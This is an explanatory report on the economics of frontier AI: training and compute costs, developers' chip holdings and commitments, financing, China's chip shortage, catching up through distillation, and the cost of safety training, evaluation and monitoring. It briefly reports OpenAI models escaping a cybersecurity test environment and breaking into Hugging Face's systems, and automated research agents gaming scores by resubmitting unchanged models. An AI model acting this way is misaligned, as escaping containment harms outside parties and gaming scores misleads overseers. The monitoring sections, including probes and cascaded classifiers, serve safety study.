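Newcomers can try to build a frontier model on a smaller budget. Reflection AI, the start-up that trained Beam, has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. That is five to ten times the R&D compute bill for the worked model, and at most about a seventh of what the leaders spend.

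### What keeps people out

Training a model takes three times as many operations per token as running it, but this ratio is the same at every scale, so it does not determine who can afford to train one. A student who trains a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 can do in 50 minutes for less than $3.

If training took no more operations per token than running a model, pretraining the worked model would cost $6 million instead of $18 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5-fold a year, so less than eleven months of growth would cancel the saving.

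Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The newer estimate is 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies the cost by 43 over three years rather than by 14. This is consistent with Epoch AI's other trends. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which together imply that cost grows about 3.4-fold a year. But Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

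If final training runs still take about a tenth of R&D compute spending, a frontier developer spends $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion a year on them, spread over several models. The billion-dollar run Cottier projected has therefore happened or is close.

### Paying before the first sale

A developer pays for nearly all of its R&D compute before the model earns anything, and the amount doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. If a subscription costs $20 a month and serving a subscriber costs $8, each subscriber contributes $144 a year. A developer that spends $12 billion on R&D compute would then need about 83 million subscribers to recover it in a year, while one that spends $180 million would need 1.25 million.

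Companies that already have many customers can more easily afford to build a frontier model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. A smaller company with an equally good model would have to spread the same development cost over far less revenue.

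It would also have to hurry. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first. A task that costs $10 when a model can first do it would cost about $3.40 three months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors catch up.

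A company whose AI revenue doesn't cover its costs can rely for a time on investors or on income from other businesses. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising revenue. Anthropic relied on investors in 2025, when it had expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion, according to late-2025 company projections cited by Epoch AI. OpenAI needs investors to cover a much larger gap. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, the company expected in July to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. It also projected that its revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion this year to $350 billion in 2030.

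### Who has the chips

A developer with enough money still has to find chips to spend it on. Epoch AI estimates the compute available to the five developers it believes have the most. The figures are in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure counts as 2.3 H100s, regardless of its memory or connections.

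| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

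The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to convert this to a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million chips, which is close to the first estimate. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because SpaceX has published details of its data centres near Memphis.

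The main evidence of Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival and has an interest in the answer. The figure would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Its chips may have been cheaper, or much of its capacity may have arrived late in the year. The estimate is still plausible, since one Amazon campus in Indiana supplied about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

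Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, but it rents many to other companies and uses others for products such as advertising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of Google's total. Meta's laboratory shares its chips with the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. The estimated ranges for DeepMind and OpenAI overlap so much that DeepMind may well have had more compute.

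Roughly 50% to 60% of the world's operating AI compute lay outside these five developers, so a newcomer with enough money could rent capacity instead of building its own data centres. But it would have to outbid the current users, which has become expensive. For large contracts signed in 2025, Epoch AI assumes a price of $1.20 to $1.50 per H100-equivalent hour. Since October 2026, Google has been paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour.

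SpaceX owns one of the five developers, yet it has rented all of its first large data centre and part of its second to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Evidently, training models isn't always the best use of a company's chips, even when the company owns a developer.

The share of the world's compute held outside the largest developers may shrink. In an illustration that Epoch AI doesn't offer as a forecast, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that point, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, and continuing to quadruple it every year would require more spending than the world economy could support in its present form.

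### Why the commitments come to so many different totals

Published totals for what Anthropic has agreed to spend on compute range from $276 billion to $901 billion. They could all be right, because they include different things as of different dates.

The lowest figure is the minimum that Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) divides it into $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

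*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres that developers build and manage for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Adding both to the cloud minimum gives $522 billion. Forlini's own total of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. An earlier count of $517 billion, in Parekh's newsletter (*AI*, 2026), dates from September, before some of the deals.

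The highest figure includes all purchase and lease obligations, though most are for computing. It comes from an amended filing of 10 November and covers payments as late as 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030.

OpenAI's totals are plans, not signed obligations. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. In a July presentation, the figure was $856 billion, but it covered "computing power and infrastructure", so Stan warns that some of the increase may be a change of definition. The closest like-for-like comparison through 2030 is probably OpenAI's $856 billion against Anthropic's $452 billion, but OpenAI's figure is a projection and Anthropic's is a contractual minimum, so Anthropic could spend much more.

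The near-term figure is more useful for judging risk. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year, so it must keep growing to cover these payments, even before paying its staff. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

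### Borrowing on a supplier's credit

Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. It could not have paid for this itself. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that outside investors have since provided.

Investors led by the firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion for chips for Anthropic to use. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

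Broadcom's promise lowers the interest. Investors accepted 5.75% on the largest protected portion, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't protect. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's promise alone saves somewhat less than that, because the protected investors are also repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack rents the buildings and provides the space to Anthropic. Google covers part of the investors' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

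The supplier can also lend directly. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's loans cover Anthropic's chip rent and charge 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

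Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. The evidence is good, but it comes from a company whose revenue was growing very fast and whose suppliers wanted to sell it chips. A newcomer with neither advantage would pay at least the 8.5% rate, if it could borrow on this scale at all. The suppliers also have mixed motives, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. They have considerable influence over who can stay at the frontier.

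### China has money and too few chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its machines and a cost of $6.4 billion. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 was 21 times Horinger's.

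Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Epoch AI assumes about 980 for Nvidia's and Google's chips in 2025. China can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity, but only if it has enough chips.

The shortage starts with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two leads gives a gap in total computing output of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Smuggling can't close this gap, because even if Huawei secretly obtained ten times its domestic memory supply, its output in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

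Chinese developers can also use foreign chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a month.

China can still train good models. If Horinger's chips performed like H100s at 40% utilisation, they could pretrain the model in the worked example in just over three days. The shortage has a greater effect on experiments and serving, which use most of a frontier developer's compute.

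### The case that entry is widening

An organisation that can't afford a frontier model may not need one, since models with last year's abilities soon become cheap. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

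The price of reaching a given score falls at different rates for different tasks, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games up to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The decline slows over time, to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches the score.

Other studies find slower declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, using an earlier set of benchmark prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by only about half in a year, and that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

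Roodman tracks the cheapest way to do something that was already possible, so that measure is better for judging whether old abilities become affordable. Zhu tracks prices across the whole market, and the resulting cost per task is closer to what a company pays when it moves to newer models. Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate considerably, so a precise figure like 13 needs some caution.

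These prices are for using a model. The cost of training one to a given ability also falls, but how fast is very unclear. An estimate cited earlier has the compute needed falling about threefold a year. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a mean of roughly 44- to 58-fold and a median of 16-fold. It omits many closed models because their training compute is unknown, which could bias the result. At constant chip prices, matching the model in the worked example a year later would take $6 million of compute at the threefold rate, or little more than $1 million at the 16-fold rate.

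Followers also spend less on research. The leader pays for failed experiments, and once it has shown that something works, others can skip most of them. Published papers and open weights reveal much of the recipe, and employees who change jobs bring some of the rest.

Followers can also learn directly from the leader's model. They can send it a few million problems, collect the answers and train on them, which is distillation without the owner's cooperation. If the leader charges $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of worked solutions cost $100,000, while the model that wrote them may have cost billions of dollars to produce. Leading developers generally forbid this use in their terms of service, and they can hide the model's reasoning or block suspicious accounts. But a follower's queries need only be a small share of their traffic, and it can also buy access through intermediaries.

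The best evidence that catching up works is how small the gap has become. The strongest open-weight models come mainly from Chinese companies, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The lag depends on how it is measured, because the average gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, which would correspond to nearly seven months at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Heavily distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Even so, followers with a small fraction of the leaders' compute are only months behind.

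### Why the frontier stays expensive

While old abilities get cheaper, the price of the newest ones keeps rising. Consider a developer that can just afford a frontier training run today and never increases its budget. If the cost of a frontier run grows *g*-fold a year and the cost of matching an existing model falls *a*-fold a year, the frontier model released *t* years from now will come within that budget after a further

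$$\text{lag} = t \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln a}$$

years. The lag keeps growing however quickly old models get cheaper. With *g* at 3.5 and a threefold yearly fall in the compute required, made 4.5-fold by improving chips, the developer could match the frontier model of three years from now about two and a half years after its release. With the 16-fold estimate, it would take about 14 months.

Real followers are doing better than that, so they must be raising their own budgets, learning from the leaders, or both. A company that trains on the answers of a rival's model can't easily surpass that model. And if the leaders stopped selling access to their best models, followers would have to pay for more of the research themselves.

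Leaders also benefit from falling prices. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier developers' own models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. In the GPQA example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one. When a follower arrives four months late, the leader may already be selling the same ability for less than the follower needs to charge.

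More organisations can run, adapt and train strong models each year, but the cost of building a frontier model is rising faster than the budgets of all but a few companies. Other developers can stay close to the frontier for as long as they can copy the leaders.

### What universities and public programmes can do

Governments have built shared computers for researchers who can't afford commercial prices. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 chips that are each roughly as fast as an H100. Together they equal 0.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but they could pretrain the model in the worked example in about 48 days.

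In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6*PD* rule, pretraining took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 70% of the worked model's total. Apertus shows that public institutions can train large models and let anyone inspect the data and methods, which few companies do.

A large pretraining run may not be the best use of a shared machine. Isambard-AI could provide about 48 million chip-hours in a year, enough for seven pretraining runs the size of the worked model's at 40% utilisation. It could instead give a thousand research groups 48,000 chip-hours each, worth about $140,000 per group at market prices. One group could use its share to train more than 500 models, each with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which is more models than were used to derive the Chinchilla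 rule. Other useful work, such as the correction to the Chinchilla formula, takes almost no compute.

Open weights help universities most. A researcher can rent eight chips, examine the internal workings of a model a few months behind the frontier, retrain it and test what changes. Paid access to a closed model allows only testing. But access to open weights is fragile, because companies may stop publishing them when it no longer suits them.

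Small experiments can't settle every question, because some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, or only after reinforcement learning on a scale that no university can afford. The reinforcement-learning study by Khatri and colleagues used more than eight times a group's share in the example above, even though it mostly used a small model. Outsiders need the developers' cooperation to study frontier training.

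A government that decided to compete at the frontier would need more than a larger academic cluster. It would need $12 billion to $25 billion a year for R&D compute at today's level, and the capacity to use that compute. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If training costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run would cost about twelve times as much by the time the data centre opened.

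## Budgeting for safety testing, training and monitoring

Developers pay once to train a model to behave well, again at each release to test it, and on every request if they monitor what it does. Researchers call the extra cost of making a model safe the alignment tax, and they often count delays and lost ability as well as money. For the worked model, most safety training and testing costs much less than pretraining. Monitoring can add from 1% to more than 20% to the cost of serving, depending on its design.

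### Safety work during training

In 2022, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, by training it on answers written by people and then using reinforcement learning based on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these two stages took 4.9 and 60 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, where one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Together they used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. This comparison leaves out the pay of the people who wrote and ranked the answers. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, but mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss.

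It's hard to say how much of this was safety work, because the same training made the model more useful. Developers have since come to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, but mostly to improve reasoning and programming. They generally don't publish how much of that spending is for safety.

A developer may also want to remove dangerous material from the pretraining text. A filter model with *P*_f parameters that reads every training token once uses 2*P*_f*D* operations, while training uses 6*PD*, so the added share is

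$$\frac{2P_f D}{6PD} = \frac{P_f}{3P}$$

For the worked model, a filter with 10 billion parameters adds a thirtieth to the cost of pretraining, or about $420,000, while one with a billion parameters adds $42,000.

The cost of repairing a fault depends on how much of the training the developer has to redo. The figures below use the earlier prices and an assumed length of 1,000 tokens per example.

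| Repair to the worked model | Operations | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on 2,400 corrective examples | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | $2 |
| Repeating reinforcement learning | 9 × 10²³ | $2.2 million |
| Repeating pretraining with different data | 9 × 10²⁴ | $12.5 million |

The first repair uses little compute, so most of its cost comes from finding the right examples and checking that they haven't damaged anything else. The last repair also delays the release by about two months, which gives a developer a strong incentive to look for a cheaper fix even when the fault comes from the pretraining data.

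### Testing each release

An evaluation runs the model on a set of tasks and scores the results, so its cost depends on the number of tokens. *Workerville* (2026), a study of the safety of AI agents, used between 231 and 281 million input tokens and 5 to 14 million output tokens for each of the six models it tested. At the worked model's serving costs, one of these evaluations would typically cost about $80. The actual costs are unknown, partly because the companies that served the models didn't report cached tokens consistently.

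Testing the most that agents can do takes many more tokens. Suppose the developer gives the example model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, and every attempt uses its whole token budget. The table assumes the model reads three tokens for each one it writes, and it leaves out the extra cost of long histories.

| Budget per attempt | Total tokens | Developer's cost | Outsider's cost at $10 per million tokens |
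| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2 billion | $970 | $20,000 |
| 10 million | 20 billion | $9,700 | $200,000 |
| 100 million | 200 billion | $97,000 | $2 million |

Even the largest budget in the table costs the developer less than 1% as much as the pretraining run. Testing costs much more for an outsider who pays retail prices, so free or discounted access makes a big difference to independent evaluation. The table covers one suite and one version of the model, but developers test several versions before a release, in several areas of risk, and also pay experts to write tasks and read transcripts. There seems to be no published figure for a frontier developer's total spending on evaluating one release.

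Rare failures are harder to budget for. If a model completes *n* independent tests without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. At 11 cents for a short agent task with an ideal cache, those tests would cost $330,000. In the high-use forecast, agents perform 10 million tasks a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would still happen about ten times a day.

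### Why a small budget can understate ability

An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that could never have finished it. If a model needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a skilled person, then with a cap of four million tokens it fails every task that would take that person more than four hours, even tasks it could finish with more tokens.

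The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that tasks that take people longer also require more compute, so a fixed compute budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. Newer models also benefit more from extra compute. The gap between a model's score under a token limit and what it can do with more tokens can therefore widen from one generation to the next, and a test that was adequate last year may now be misleading.

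Making too few attempts causes the same problem. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A user who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested three ways of giving models more compute: larger token budgets, summarising the history when it grows too long, and allowing repeated submissions. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics, difficult academic questions and command-line tasks. The paper recommends reporting ability as a curve over a range of budgets and comparing model generations at equal budgets.

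Some models gain very little from using more tokens, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated a range of token limits for two models on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. One of them, Model E, regularly used up its budget but hardly improved with a much larger one. It may have been repeating unproductive steps. On 161 general tasks in *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased Gemini-3.1-Pro's score by 23.6 percentage points, nearly all of it in the step from medium to high. GPT-5.4's score stayed within 3.7 points throughout, though the model wrote more than twice as many tokens.

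An evaluator can't choose the right budget in advance from another model's results. UK AISI describes the choice as a trade-off between underestimating the model and paying for unproductive tokens. The sensible approach is to raise the budget until the score levels off, but for the strongest models and hardest tasks that may take more money than a public institute has. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A low score on a small budget is weak evidence of safety, even if the evaluation meets a legal duty to test.

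### Monitoring every request

A monitor is a second model that reads what users send and what the main model writes. A model's operations per token are proportional to its number of parameters, so a 10-billion-parameter monitor that reads every token once increases the serving operations for the model in the worked example by a tenth.

The monitor adds less than a tenth to the dollar cost because it only reads text and doesn't generate any. An exchange with a 1,500-token prompt and a 500-token reply costs $0.00097 to serve. Reading all 2,000 tokens with the smaller model at 40% utilisation costs $0.000056, or 6% as much.

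This holds only if the monitor reads each token once. In the earlier agent task, the main model made 50 calls with a history of 140,000 tokens, and a cache reduced the new text to 80,000 tokens. A monitor without its own cache would reread the entire history at every call, for a total of 7 million tokens. It would use more than twice as many operations as the main model, despite being a tenth of the size.

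#### Screening only some of the traffic

A developer can save money by having a small model read everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the first model has *P*₁ parameters, the second has *P*₂, and a fraction *e* of the traffic goes on to the second, the addition to serving operations is

$$\frac{P_1 + eP_2}{P}$$

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first model screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a second model roughly three times its size. With a 10-billion-parameter second model, the same proportions would add 4.3% to the worked model's serving operations, compared with 10% if the second model checked all traffic. The first model accounts for 77% of the added operations, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending on only 1% of traffic would still add 3.4%,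 so further savings have to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

Anthropic built a first stage that uses little compute by reusing the main model's computation. A linear probe multiplies the numbers the model has already produced for a token by trained weights and adds up the results to score how suspicious the text is. For the worked model, a probe on one layer would have 10,240 weights and take about 20,000 operations per token, a ten-millionth of what the model uses. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula reduces to *eP*₂/*P*, which is 1% for the worked model if a tenth of the traffic goes to the larger monitor. In a related experiment, Anthropic tried adding one extra layer to the main model's computation, which adds a little over 1% to the compute of a model with 80 layers.

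The measured overheads fell similarly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported 23.7% for Anthropic's first system, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the latest one. The figures in the two middle rows are rough calculations from the cost ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Design | Added compute |
| --- | --- |
| Separate models for prompts and replies | 23.7% |
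| One model that reads both together | about 36% |
| Small model first, larger one for suspicious exchanges | about 7% |
| Probe first, then a probe and a separate model together | about 1% |

Better design accounts for only part of the improvement. The first percentage is relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the last is relative to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Because Opus 4 is more expensive, the same monitor adds a smaller percentage to its cost. Updated models and more efficient software also helped. In the third row, replacing the second-stage model alone cut its cost threefold.

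Another drawback is that the system wrongly blocks some harmless requests. The first system raised refusals of such requests by 0.38 percentage points, while the latest refused 0.05% of them in a month of real traffic. On a service with a billion exchanges a day, that would mean 3.8 million wrong refusals a day with the first system and 500,000 with the latest.

#### Paying for judgement

A classifier gives a score, but harder cases may need a model that reasons about the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some recent launches such reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute. OpenAI often releases a model with strict policies and a lot of checking, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks. It uses small classifiers to choose what needs review, and sometimes reviews text after the reply has begun so the user doesn't have to wait.

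OpenAI also trains its main models to reason about safety policies. That reasoning is expensive because the main model has to write it. If the model in the worked example wrote 200 extra tokens about the rules before each 500-token reply, the exchange would use 10% more tokens but cost 23% more. That increase is about four times what the 10-billion-parameter monitor adds. Developers don't seem to publish how many tokens their models use for this reasoning.

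Monitoring inside a laboratory can be more expensive than monitoring ordinary customers, because agents in training run code and use tools. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. Probes now check every token the monitored models write, and they pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's more capable models, and all tool use by Astra, which is more capable still.

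OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though it varies substantially between workloads. This is much less than 20% of all its compute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. In the worked model's reinforcement learning stage, writing attempts takes a quarter of the operations and 57% of the chip time at 10% utilisation. A 20% overhead on the writing alone would add 5% to the stage's operations or 11% to its chip time, so the $2.2 million stage would cost at most about $250,000 more.

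In response, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The top of that range is more than the cost of the worked model's pretraining run.

### What developers have promised and disclosed

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to this, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips, and OpenAI disbanded it after less than a year. The sources were anonymous, but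 Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, its four-year total would be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 times the first year's amount. A fifth of the first year's amount, given each year for four years, would come to 0.8 times that amount, or 2% of the total. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% a year or 5% a year. At 5% a year, the team's share would be 0.5% of the total.

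Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the share of compute the team received at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. Even that could be consistent with the pledge if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but the team didn't last that long. For outsiders to check such a pledge, it would need to specify the total it is a share of, the period it covers and what counts as safety work.

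Later disclosures are about actual use, but each is a share of something different.

| Figure | Share of what |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| OpenAI, October 2025, up to 16% | Total compute in some launches, for safety reasoning |
| OpenAI, August 2026, about 20% | Inference compute being monitored, as an addition |
| Anthropic, July 2026, about 6% | AI research and development compute in one week |

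Anthropic's figure is the closest to a general answer. If that share held for a full year in which R&D compute cost $12 billion, safety work would use about $720 million of compute, several times the total development cost of the model in the worked example. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI don't seem to have published comparable figures.

Olson's (2026) opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, uses a rough estimate of staffing to argue that spending on safety roles looks negligible compared with spending on making systems more powerful. However, headcount is becoming a poorer measure of safety research as AI agents do more of the work.

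### Buying safety research with inference

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten known faults out of models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models. Each trial had about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours.

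The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.9 would close 75% of the gap to a score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results from several benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

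The agents made progress on all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960. About 150 half-hour trials need 75 chip-hours, which would cost another $516 at the November price for an H200. The search for one fix would therefore cost about $1,500, not counting the cost of scoring the methods and running the models that checked the agents' work. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. Anthropic reports that the agents' 800 hours of research cost about $18,000,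 or $22 an hour, but that included training as well as inference.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas.

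The researchers then had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but the comparison is skewed in the experiment's favour. The agent optimised its score on the same ten faults that the audit measured, while production training must address many others, and the early version had already received some safety training.

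This kind of research works when trials are short and a benchmark can score them. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when agents work for days. If each of 150 trials used eight H200s for three days, the chips would cost about $590,000 instead of $516. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also argues that agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, which would leave a developer wrongly confident that a model was safe.

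Cheating also adds to the cost. Monitors found 39 cases in 1,601 trials, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Finding them required reading every transcript, which takes more inference.

### Does competition squeeze safety spending?

A developer that spends more on safety than its rivals has less to spend on better models or lower prices. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's 20% overhead will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. This is partly right. An overhead that grows with use costs a small company less than a large one, but fixed costs, such as secure test environments and large evaluations, take up a larger share of a newcomer's budget.

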